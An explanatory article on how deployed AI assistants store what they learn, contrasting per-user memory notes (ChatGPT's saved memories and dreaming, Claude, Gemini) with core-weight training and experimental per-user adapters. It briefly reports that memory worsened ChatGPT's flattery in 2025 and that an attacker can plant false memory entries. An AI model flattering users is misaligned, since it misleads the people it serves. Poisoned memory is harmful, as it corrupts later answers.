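# Per-user memory and core-weight learning in deployed AI systems, and why they are kept separate

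## Where a deployed AI system can store what it learns

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a language model and the software around it. The model is a neural network. Its weights (or parameters) are a very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how likely each possible output is for a given input. A company runs the same main model for all its customers, so every user shares that model's weights, called its core weights. The surrounding software manages accounts, keeps chat histories and assembles the text that the model reads.

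Most assistants remember things about the people who use them, and most improve from one version to the next. Both are learning in the everyday sense, but they happen in different places. What an assistant remembers about one person, called per-user memory, usually sits outside the core weights, in a store of notes that the software supplies to the model when that person returns. Improvements for everybody come from new core weights, which developers produce in planned training runs. Researchers call any learning after release, in either place, continual learning. The term used to be narrower. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that long concentrated on updating parameters and has since widened to include memory, skill libraries and other components outside the model.

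Suppose a user asks an assistant for dinner ideas and mentions that she is vegetarian. The system can keep this fact in the conversation, save it to a memory store, or add it to a training set used to update its weights.

### The conversation

While producing an answer, a model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, including her remark, and any documents the user has attached. When she asks for a soup recipe three messages later, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, and the recipe leaves out chicken stock even though the model's weights have not changed. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism behind this in-context learning as attention, the part of the network through which text already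 in the window influences each new word.

A new chat starts without the user's earlier remark in its context window. In-context learning "changes nothing persistently", according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the size of the window limits how much it can take in. Keeping one chat open indefinitely does not solve the problem, because long contexts take more computation to process and, as Dorovatas and colleagues note, performance falls as they grow. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat relies on in-context learning alone. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it neither uses nor creates memories, and OpenAI does not train on it.

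### The memory store

To remember next month that a user is vegetarian, the assistant has to write it down. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences among the details people typically ask ChatGPT to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, includes "I'm vegetarian" as one of its examples. One of OpenAI's checks on the feature is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal prep suggestions gets vegetarian-friendly ones.

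*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the work of a memory system into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation picks out whatever may be useful later from a conversation, such as a note that the user is vegetarian. Evolution fits the new note into the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and dropping entries that have little use. If the user later mentions that she has started eating fish, evolution should replace the old note. Retrieval searches the store for entries relevant to the current task and puts them in the context window. If she asks for packed lunches in a new chat next month, the model reads something like "the user is vegetarian" along with her question. The model's weights haven't changed, so the note affects the answer only because it is in the context window.

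The system can therefore lose the fact by never saving it or by not retrieving it when it matters. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT selects which of the available information is relevant to a response. The system saves memories as ordinary text, which people can inspect. Claude saves them as separate topics while the user chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read, correct or delete each topic, and that a correction applies to every conversation from then on.

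### The weights

Third, the developer could put her chat into a training set. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. Each round of training adjusts the weights slightly, so that words such as "right" or "around" become more probable.

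One such adjustment is a gradient step. It starts from the loss, L, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the next word is "right", a model that gave it a 10% probability has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 60% has a loss of about 0.5. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program multiplies each entry by a small number called the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the weight. If a weight is 0.8, its gradient entry is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the weight becomes 0.795. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times, usually averaging the loss over a batch of examples each time.

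Suppose a user mentions that she doesn't eat meat, and the model replies with a good meat-free recipe. A training step on that chat makes similar recipes slightly more probable after similar remarks from anyone, but it doesn't store her diet as a fact about her. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* explains that the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat to improve Claude. The training data therefore wouldn't connect the diet to her. Training can teach a model facts about a particular person only if the text identifies that person.

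Developers usually change a large model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, rather than retraining it from scratch. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities or knowledge when it trains on something new.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while keeping the model's original weights frozen. This takes fewer computing resources than fine-tuning all the weights. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

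A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Developers can test it, release it or go back to it later.

### The two updates as formulas

A language model does not compute a single answer. It computes probabilities for many possible answers, and the software draws one of them. For user u, the assistant draws its answer y from

p(y | x, m_u; θ)

where x is the text of the current session, m_u is the memory that belongs to user u, and θ (theta) stands for the core weights. Strictly speaking, only the part of m_u that retrieval selects reaches the model. Her remark begins in x. From there it can move into m_u, or have an effect on θ.

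Memory changes by an edit. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, with φ for the new material from a conversation, the edit is

m_u ← E(F(m_u, φ))

Training changes the weights by gradient steps:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Each user u has a separate memory, m_u, but all users share the same weights, θ. Editing m_u doesn't change how the system computes answers for anyone else. Changing θ alters the function that produces everyone's answers, including answers to people who never mention the subject of the update. Nobody would notice the difference after one small step, but they may after a whole training run.

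The note is also much easier to undo than the weight update. If the user deletes it, the assistant goes back to treating her as it did before, unless the fact is also in another note or in a past chat that the system can search. θ has no single entry to delete, because her chat changed many weights by tiny amounts, and those changes are mixed with the changes from all the other examples. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would remove her chat's contribution, but it would also remove everything else the model has learned since then.

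Because the fact can sit in three places, someone can trace a change in behaviour by clearing those places one at a time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, recommends this kind of test, which involves clearing the context, removing the records, and restoring the old weights to see when the improvement disappears. The vegetarian user can easily do the first two checks by opening a new chat and deleting her saved memories, but only the developer can restore the old weights. If the assistant still suggests tofu after her two checks, that is weak evidence that the fact is in the weights, because it may suggest tofu to anybody.

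### How developers train and release new weights

In controlled training, the developer selects data, uses it to change the model's weights in a planned run, and tests the result before release. The details differ between companies, but the order of these steps is much the same.

The developer first collects training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists public web pages, material from partners, text generated by other models, and data that OpenAI and its vendors created for training. It also lists interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI may use these interactions if users' settings allow it.

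OpenAI then filters the data for quality, safety and illegal content, removes duplicates and tries to reduce the amount of personal information.

Training has several stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI started with a base model that had already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training program scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and OpenAI combined several, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

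The new checkpoint then goes through tests. OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, had experienced staff talk to it at length, and checked whether it met the company's safety standard. If the results were good, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, kept the rest on the old one, and compared how the two groups responded.

Release can also happen in stages. OpenAI's launch page *GPT‑6 Astra* announced access to the model for selected organisations first, then over the following days for paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on OpenAI's models. Meanwhile, the company keeps the previous checkpoint so that it can switch the service back if the new one causes problems. This is called a rollback, a term that also covers returning a memory store to an earlier state.

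A memory edit takes effect without a test run or a staged release. A note about a user's diet, for example, applies from her next conversation, and if it is wrong, only she gets the wrong recipes.

### Four levels of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts systems by what can change after release. It starts with a frozen system, which does not adapt, and adds three levels of continual learning.

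| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | The vegetarian user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over, even between questions | She has to mention her diet in every question |
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | Later recipes in the same chat leave out meat |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Recipes next month leave out meat |
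| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | Her chats shift the model's own tendencies |

"Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in most writing about AI, where it usually means only that the weights do not change. An ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is classed here as learning in context rather than frozen, because its tenth answer depends on the previous nine.

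Pacchiardi and colleagues write the output as a draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the latest input and z is the system's internal state. The state includes the earlier conversation, the memories and the weights, and the levels differ in which of these can change. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value. In the others, the same question can get a different answer a month later, so a test on the day of release covers only the first value of z.

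Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the parameter-based level for systems that adapt continuously and automatically, which excludes new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning by a user. By that rule, ChatGPT with memory is a storage-based system, even though OpenAI trains later models on its conversations. The rule works well when versions are months apart, but it gets harder to apply as that gap shrinks.

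Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that storage and parameter updates can each be separate for every user or shared by all. A company could keep one notebook that all its customers' assistants read, or train a separate adapter for each customer. Where a system stores what it learns is therefore a different question from whom the learning affects. The two are easy to confuse because today's main assistants usually keep separate notes for each user, while all users share the same weights.

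### What a chat does to the model

A chat does not change the model while it is going on, though many people believe it does. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Does chatgpt learn from previous conversations?*, one user reports that ChatGPT sometimes gives thanks for new information and promises to use it in future, and suspects that this is only politeness. The user is right, because the promise is just more output text, and producing text does not start a gradient step. Information survives the session only if the software saves a note or keeps a searchable copy of the chat. The University of Sydney (2025) likewise explains that products store information about a user at the application level, and that the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

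Chats can also reach the weights. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answers "Yes" when asked whether it trained on user interactions, and explains that it may use chats when people allow it or send feedback. Saved memories can also become training data. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that the company may use them, as well as chats, to improve its models when the relevant setting is on.

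A user's remark that she is vegetarian can serve as a note in her next chat and later, with a much fainter effect, as one training example among many. The delay between the newest training data and a model's release can be fairly short. The latest training data for GPT-6 Astra dates from 6 August 2026, and OpenAI put the model on the EU market four weeks later, on 3 September. OpenAI does not specify whether the last additions to the data included any chats.

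## ChatGPT's memory: notes about one user, read by a shared model

ChatGPT was the first major assistant to remember its users between chats. The feature launched in April 2024 as a list of short notes. A year later OpenAI added a background process that summarises old chats, and since June 2026 a new version of that process has handled all of ChatGPT's memory. In every version, the memory is text about one user, read by a model that all users share.

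### Saved memories

OpenAI tested memory on a small share of users in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) includes examples of a user who owns a coffee shop, another whose toddler loves jellyfish, and a kindergarten teacher who likes 50-minute lessons. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember such a detail, or ChatGPT could pick it up from the conversation.

The model saves a note through a tool, a function in the surrounding software that runs when the model outputs a message in the right form. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, found the instructions for this tool in ChatGPT's system prompt, the text from OpenAI that the model reads at the start of every conversation. He reports that the tool is called "bio" and that whatever the model sends to it appears in later conversations in a block labelled "model set context".

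When the vegetarian user mentions her diet, the model can write both a reply to her and a one-line note for the tool. Her next chat starts with that note in the context window. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has also shown her a "Memory updated" notice, which lets her open the list and delete the note.

OpenAI now describes this first version as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The best outside evidence suggests that ChatGPT saved most notes without such an instruction. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, who requested their ChatGPT records under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, in which about one user message in eleven led to an entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with words such as "remember",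 "save" or "note that". A word list misses requests phrased in other ways, so the true share of unrequested notes is probably somewhat below 96%. It would have to be far lower to fit OpenAI's description, unless any plain statement about oneself counts as a strong cue.

Under the GDPR's definitions, 28% of the entries contained personal data and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, mostly about health. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI had promised in 2024 to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. These shares are rough because GPT-4o sorted the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100. Dash and colleagues also classed 52% of the entries as psychological, including one that recorded a user's fear of failure over big career decisions.

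### Dreaming

A saved note stays unchanged until someone deletes it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory, which it calls dreaming. A background process goes through a user's past chats and keeps a summary of them up to date, whether or not the user has asked ChatGPT to remember anything. Paying users got it first. In June 2025 free users got a lighter version that carried over only recent conversations.

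Johann Rehberger's investigation for Embrace The Red, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, points out that OpenAI did not publish how the summary reached the model. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) says he first guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats for passages relevant to each question. After reading Rehberger's findings, he concluded that ChatGPT inserted one detailed summary into the context window at the start of every new chat.

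Willison then got ChatGPT to print the summary. It covered preferred styles of answer, past topics, personal facts and usage statistics. The personal facts included Willison's location in Half Moon Bay, California, a fondness for pelicans, and experiments with prickly pear syrup. The statistics included the age of the account in weeks and a rating of 25% of recent messages as "good interaction quality". Willison found the choice of what to include fairly tasteful. For instance, a request to talk like a Russian walrus did not dominate the profile. But Willison objected to having all of it in every conversation.

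### The June 2026 version

For a year ChatGPT used both kinds of memory because dreaming was not yet good enough to work alone. The saved notes went out of date and could contradict each other. Thurrott (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's FAQ in which one note records that the user is training for a marathon and another that the user has a sprained ankle.

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a version of dreaming that could replace the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can switch back to the list, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

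OpenAI explains the benefit with the example of a trip to Singapore. A user who lives in California mentions in May that she is going to Singapore in July. The system saves a note, which helps with her itinerary. In July she asks for somewhere to have dinner in Singapore that night, and the system saves a note that she is there. In August, back home, she asks for take-out that is still open. If the outdated note is in the context window, the model uses it as intended and answers for the wrong city. In OpenAI's illustration, the model answers as if it were 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's delivery there.

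With dreaming, the background process has already rewritten the entry about her planned trip to Singapore to record that she went in July 2026. The model reads the new sentence and suggests restaurants near her home. In p(y | x, m_u; θ), only her memory, m_u, has changed, and the weights θ are the same.

This upkeep takes computing power. To save a note, the model writes one line during a chat, whereas dreaming has to process many chats for each user and repeat this as things change. OpenAI cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to free users roughly fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the new version, but it did not explain how it achieved the reduction. It also doubled the memory's capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers.

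### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI compared the three versions on three abilities. The first is carrying facts forward, which means using something the user mentioned in an earlier chat. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera. The second is following preferences, which covers constraints such as a vegetarian diet, instructions such as not bringing up a certain person again, and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco. The third is staying current, which is tested with questions whose right answer changes over time, like the one about take-out.

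| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reports seven of these nine scores. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Chaudhary (2026), *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up*. The 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026). This source is less reliable because it also claims that OpenAI gave no 2025 figure for that test.

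A score as low as 9.4% is still plausible, because the 2024 system didn't rewrite notes after their dates had passed. If the score is right, most of the improvement in staying current came from the first version of dreaming, which added about 43 percentage points. The 2026 version added another 23.

The new system still fails about one in six fact questions and one in four time-dependent questions. It does worst on preference questions, failing more than one in four. For these, the model has to recognise when a note is relevant as well as recall it. Even with a note about a user's diet in the context window, the model can suggest chicken to someone whose diet excludes it if it doesn't recognise that the note matters to a question about meal prep.

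### What the user can see and correct

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what memory can now draw on: past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions from the user. ChatGPT looks for context in these sources when it is likely to help, rather than searching them all for every answer. It may also add remembered details to a web search, so when the vegetarian user asks for a restaurant, the query can include her diet.

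She can check the memory in two places. The memory summary is an overview of what ChatGPT may use, and she can type a correction into it or highlight a passage that is wrong. A list called Sources appears under some answers and shows which chats, notes, files or emails contributed to the answer.

The memory summary leaves out some details, and Sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. If the summary doesn't mention a user's diet, ChatGPT may still remember it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the original chat or file in place, and removing the fact completely can take several deletions. Turning memory off stops personalisation, though OpenAI still allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

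Users could inspect the 2024 version more fully. Willison could read each note ChatGPT had recorded and delete any that were unhelpful. Users lost that control with the 2025 summary and regained part of it with the 2026 version. The loss seems to be a consequence of automatic upkeep, because a list short enough to check line by line needs the user to keep it up to date.

Users can also limit where memory applies. In August 2025, OpenAI added a project-only memory option for projects, which are folders of related chats. With this option, chats in a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and outside chats cannot refer to them. Shared projects always work this way. Temporary Chats don't read a user's existing memories by default. Since August 2026, users have been able to let them do so, and to save a Temporary Chat as a regular chat that memory can draw on.

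### Claude and Gemini

Claude, too, keeps its memory as text outside the model. When Anthropic introduced the feature in 2025, it gave Claude two tools, one to search past conversations and one to fetch recent ones. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's hidden summary because users can see when Claude looks something up and what it searches for. Searching on demand also keeps irrelevant history out of the context window. The drawback is that Claude may not search when past conversations are relevant. For example, a vegetarian who asks for soup recipes may get ones with meat if nothing in the request prompts Claude to check.

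Anthropic has since added the editable topics described earlier, which work much like ChatGPT's original list.

Google's Gemini personalises its answers with data that people already keep in Google's products. According to AI Tool Briefing, it reads from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and in June 2026 it did so only for personal accounts. This can give Gemini detailed information about someone who has hardly used it. Correcting a mistake may be harder than in ChatGPT, because the source could be an old email rather than a note about the user. ChatGPT can also connect to Gmail and other apps, which makes the two designs more similar.

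### What ChatGPT's design gives

The software puts only the current user's memory into the context window, so one person's notes do not appear in another person's chat. The model could get them another way only if they later became training data. Each account has its own memory, even when someone switches between accounts in the same app. When several people edit a shared document in ChatGPT, each uses their own assistant, and sharing the document does not share anyone's memory.

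Corrections to memory take effect quickly, though OpenAI warns that updates can take time to spread through its systems, and a change to a project's memory setting may need a few hours. New weights take far longer. Even GPT-6 Astra was released weeks after its newest training data.

The memory also survives when OpenAI replaces the model. On 12 June 2026, eight days after the new dreaming system appeared, OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT and moved its existing conversations to GPT-5.5. GPT-6 followed in October. Any of these models can read a sentence about a user's diet without conversion. If OpenAI had stored that fact in GPT-5.2's weights, it would have had to train it into each successor.

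### Where it goes wrong

Some notes are wrong from the start. Dash and colleagues found direct support in the user's own words for 84% of the entries, and some of the rest may be reasonable inferences. Chaudhary contrasts a peanut allergy that a user has mentioned with a chronic illness that the system infers from repeated questions. An inferred entry is riskier because the user never said it and may not think to look for it. An attacker can also plant a false entry.

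ChatGPT can use a correct note where the user doesn't want it. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that Willison had mentioned being there before. Memory also spoiled Willison's test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken. The model had access to Willison's home town from earlier chats, so Willison had to start the test again.

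Remembered details can cause more serious problems than a spoiled picture. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives the example of a note that a user has depression and takes Lexapro, an antidepressant. Such a note can shape answers to health questions months later. A detail from a chat about dinner can also affect a later one about work or money, without any sign that it has done so. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes an older case in which Facebook showed a man an automatic "Year in Review" with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died. Personal context can also make an assistant more sycophantic, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't prevent these problems, because the information never leaves the account it belongs to. Project-only memory helps,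 but only if the user sets up the projects.

Memory also takes up room in the context window, which adds to the drawbacks of a long context. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on the chat history that ChatGPT can refer to, but only a small part of it can inform any one answer. ChatGPT therefore has to select what to use, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's memory explained* notes that users find the selection hard to predict. It advises people with long projects to repeat the important context at the start of each session, even though memory was meant to make this unnecessary.

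The last limitation is that notes, even accurate and relevant ones, give the model information about a user but do not make it more capable. In OpenAI's photography example, the model learns from memory that a diver has a Sony camera in a Nauticam housing and two makes of underwater flash. It recommends a trigger that fits one of them and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both. Without the note, the same model gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out what fits. But the compatibility details come from shops' and manufacturers' web pages, and the ability to compare them comes from the model's weights, so a weaker model with the same note might recommend the wrong trigger.

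A note can hold a procedure as well as a fact. One of OpenAI's first examples was a user who wants meeting notes with headlines, bullet points and a list of actions at the end. The note works because the model can already write meeting notes in any format. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT won't remember someone's workflow unless they deliberately teach it, and may need reminding even then. OpenAI's three tests check whether ChatGPT uses the information it has about a person. A model could score high on them without getting any better at that person's work.

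## Writing one user's facts into model weights

A developer could do without notes by giving each user a personal adapter. Whenever user u opened a chat, the software would attach that user's adapter, Δ_u, to the shared core weights θ. The assistant would then draw its answer from

p(y | x; θ + Δ_u)

Facts stored in a user's adapter take up no room in the context window and don't have to be retrieved. The adapter might also learn habits that are hard to describe in a note, such as how the user writes. Training it doesn't change the model for anyone else. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember people mainly through text, and several 2026 experiments and some arithmetic suggest good reasons for this.

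### How an adapter stores a fact

An adapter has plenty of room for one person's facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter in some small adapters. At that rate, an adapter with 40 million parameters could hold 10 MB, or about a thousand 10 kB pages of notes. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that capacity rises with the adapter's rank but remains finite.

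The difficulty lies in how the fact gets in. To store "I'm vegetarian", the training program runs gradient steps on sentences about the user's diet, and these steps change the two small tables A and B. The layer then computes

h = Wx + BAx

for every input x, whether or not x has anything to do with food.

The smallest possible adapter has rank 1. In a layer whose inputs have only two numbers, its matrix A is a single row, such as (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying A by an input gives one number, which sets how strongly the adapter pushes the layer's output in the direction B. That number is 1 for the input (0.6, 0.8), which stands for a sentence about the user's diet, and 0.6 for (1, 0), which stands for an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence therefore gets 60% of the push. Training does nothing to reduce this, because the loss counts only sentences about the user. Real inputs have thousands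 of numbers and usually overlap less, but the adapter acts at many layers and on every word.

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) observed that an adapter that had learned a single fact changed the model's internal state at every layer and every position in the sentence. The adapter also changed how the model processed "The capital of France is".

### The damage to unrelated text

Li then measured how much this matters, using 20 synthetic users with 34 facts each. The base language model had 1.22 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants have. For each user, Li trained a rank-64 adapter on that user's facts and tested the model on ordinary text unrelated to those facts.

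The measure was bits per byte, a form of the loss L that averages over the bytes of a text. The untouched model scored 0.73, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for each byte. Personal adapters raised the loss by 1.784 on average, to about 2.5 bits per byte, and lowered the typical probability to about 17%. Every user's adapter did some damage, with increases ranging from 0.44 to 3.74. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the average increase was 1.698.

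With the adapters, the model correctly answered 99% of direct questions, such as one asking for the user's year of birth. But it correctly answered only 6% of indirect questions, which require reasoning from a fact, such as working out the user's age. On these indirect questions, 17 of the 20 users got worse results with their adapter than with the untouched model. Li argues that this happens because an adapter trained on a handful of examples memorises a fixed link from a prompt to an answer, which the rest of the model can't easily use in a longer chain of thought.

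Some of the damage probably comes from how Li trained the adapters. In separate tests, a rank-8 adapter was enough to recall 100 facts, and a larger adapter harmed unrelated text more than a smaller one did. A gentler training setup, such as a smaller adapter, might therefore have given a much lower figure than 1.784.

The loss of reasoning also depends on the base model. Li repeated the experiment on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that were already trained to follow instructions. Adding personal adapters raised the share of indirect questions these models answered by 9 to 22 percentage points, and at most 20% of users got worse results. The base model could do the reasoning itself, which hid the adapter's weakness. Commercial assistants are also trained to follow instructions and are far larger, so the figure of 17 users in 20 is a poor guide to what would happen in ChatGPT.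 Li argues that the extra loss on unrelated text occurs with any base model, because every input still passes through the adapter.

### Giving each fact an address

Li instead writes each fact into a part of the model that is not used for most text. The method builds on Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that adds a large table of numbers to an ordinary language model. At each position in a text, the model uses the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) to look up a few rows of the table.

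Suppose the fact is that a user's favourite spice is cumin. The system stores and uses it as follows:

1. It takes the tokens that come just before the answer, "favourite spice is", and puts them through a set of hash functions. A hash function always turns the same input into the same number. The results are the addresses of about 16 rows in the table.
2. It runs gradient steps on those rows alone, until the model gives "cumin" a high probability after those words. This takes about a second for one fact. If a user has more than about 30 facts, the system trains all of that user's rows together so that they interfere less with one another.
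3. It saves the new rows in a file that belongs to the user.
4. When the user sends a message, the server copies these rows into the table, computes the answer and puts the original rows back.

The model scales whatever it reads from the table by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. Writing a fact raised the gate from 0.02 to 0.99 at the words that lead up to the answer. Elsewhere in the sentence, the model read the same rows as before, so its internal state did not change. On the unrelated text, the loss rose by 0.00005 bits per byte, presumably because that text sometimes contained the same short token sequences.

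The lookup is precise, but it matches wording rather than meaning. After Li stored a fact under "My favorite spice is", the model ranked the right answer about 1,400th when the prompt was "I love the spice". Writing the fact under every likely phrasing fixes this but takes several times the resources. The model also can't combine facts stored in the rows. Given "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", it could recall each fact almost perfectly but answered only 13% of questions that required both, unless the question ended in the same words as the second fact.

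Li therefore added a reasoning adapter shared by all users. Its training examples came from ten other users, and each example contained some facts, an indirect question about them and the answer. This way, the adapter could learn to reason from personal facts without seeing any facts about the people in the test.

| | Personal adapter | Personal rows and shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions answered | 99% | 100% |
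| Indirect questions answered | 6% | 44% |
| Extra loss on unrelated text, in bits per byte | 1.784 | 0.386 |
| Storage for each user | 14.2 MB | 88 kB |

With the rows alone, the model answered 23% of the indirect questions. Nearly all of the 0.386 comes from the shared adapter, so this drawback affects every user, including those who have stored nothing. But a developer can test one shared adapter before releasing it, while testing millions of personal ones would hardly be practical. Like a memory store, the design keeps one user's facts separate from the skills that everyone uses, although both are now in the weights.

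### Where the rows overtake retrieval

Li also compared the rows with ordinary retrieval, using a model 2.5 times as large. With 34 facts to search, retrieval answered about 55% of the indirect questions, against 44% for the rows. As Li added more facts, retrieval fell behind at about 100 and trailed by 14 percentage points at 1,000. The search had become much less reliable, with its top three results including everything needed for only 9% of the questions, down from 62%.

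This crossover is weak evidence about products such as ChatGPT, because the added facts belonged to other people. The search had to find one user's fact among those of up to 30 users, whereas a per-user memory store contains only one person's notes. Meanwhile, the rows still held only the original 34 facts. When Li put 1,000 facts about one user into the rows of a smaller model, the model's first guess was right only 35% of the time, down from 68% with 100 facts.

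Retrieval also did better when Li gave it the shared reasoning adapter. With the adapter, its score fell from 54% to 47% as the collection grew, but stayed above the rows' score throughout. The rows' clearest advantage is that they use no space in the context window.

A developer can't add the rows to an existing assistant, because the model has to be trained with the table from the start. DeepSeek had not released a model of this kind, so Li trained four, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that the results hold for a model hundreds of times larger, or for the untidy facts real people mention.

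### Facts that expire

A memory system also has to drop facts that are no longer true. When ChatGPT's note about a trip to Singapore became outdated, a background process rewrote the text. An adapter can't be corrected this way because it stores facts in weights, not in sentences.

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) of Samsung Research America used a language model to generate two to four years of history for each of 909 simulated users. Some facts, such as a profession, stayed true for years, while others, such as what the user had for lunch, expired within days. They held out 15 users for testing and asked the system about facts that were still valid, which it had to give, and facts that had expired, for which the right answer was "Unknown".

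They first tried standard continual-learning methods, which aim to prevent forgetting. The best of them, PCGrad, removes the part of each new update that conflicts with recent ones. With it, the model recalled 82% of the valid facts but never answered "Unknown" about an expired one. PCGrad has no way to mark a fact as out of date, so a user who had moved house could keep getting restaurant tips for the old address.

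Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then built an adapter whose contents fade. The adapter has rank 32, so its table B has 32 columns, and the system writes each fact into only two of them. That gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs. After Δt days, each column shrinks according to

B_i ← B_i · exp(−Δt/τ_i)

where τ_i is a lifespan that the system sets when it writes to column i. With the shortest setting, 25 days, about 30% of the column's strength remains after a month. With the longest, 20,000 days, more than 99.8% remains.

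A small controller network decides whether to store each new fact, how many gradient steps to use and how long the fact should last. A second adapter, trained in advance and shared by all users, reads the result and makes the model answer "Unknown" if the trace of a fact is weak or missing.

The scores below combine both types of question and give equal weight to five kinds of fact, from stable to fleeting. The base model had 1.7 billion parameters except where noted in the table. In the retrieval systems, a language model kept a store of notes up to date and gave each note an expected lifespan.

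| System | Score |
|---|---|
| PCGrad | 0.42 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 |
| Retrieval with a model of 122 billion parameters | 0.53 |
| Retrieval with a model trained to manage the notes | 0.55 |
| Fading adapter | 0.56 |
| Retrieval, given the true lifespan of each fact | 0.64 |
| Fading adapter, given the true lifespan of each fact | 0.65 |
| Retrieval with 122 billion parameters, given the true lifespans | 0.82 |

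The fading adapter beat ordinary retrieval by 0.06, but its lead over retrieval with a trained manager is too small to be meaningful. When both systems had the true lifespan of each fact, storing facts in notes worked about as well as storing them in weights at the same model size. Judging how long a fact will stay true seems to matter more than where the system stores it. With true lifespans, the large model also used the notes far better than the small one did.

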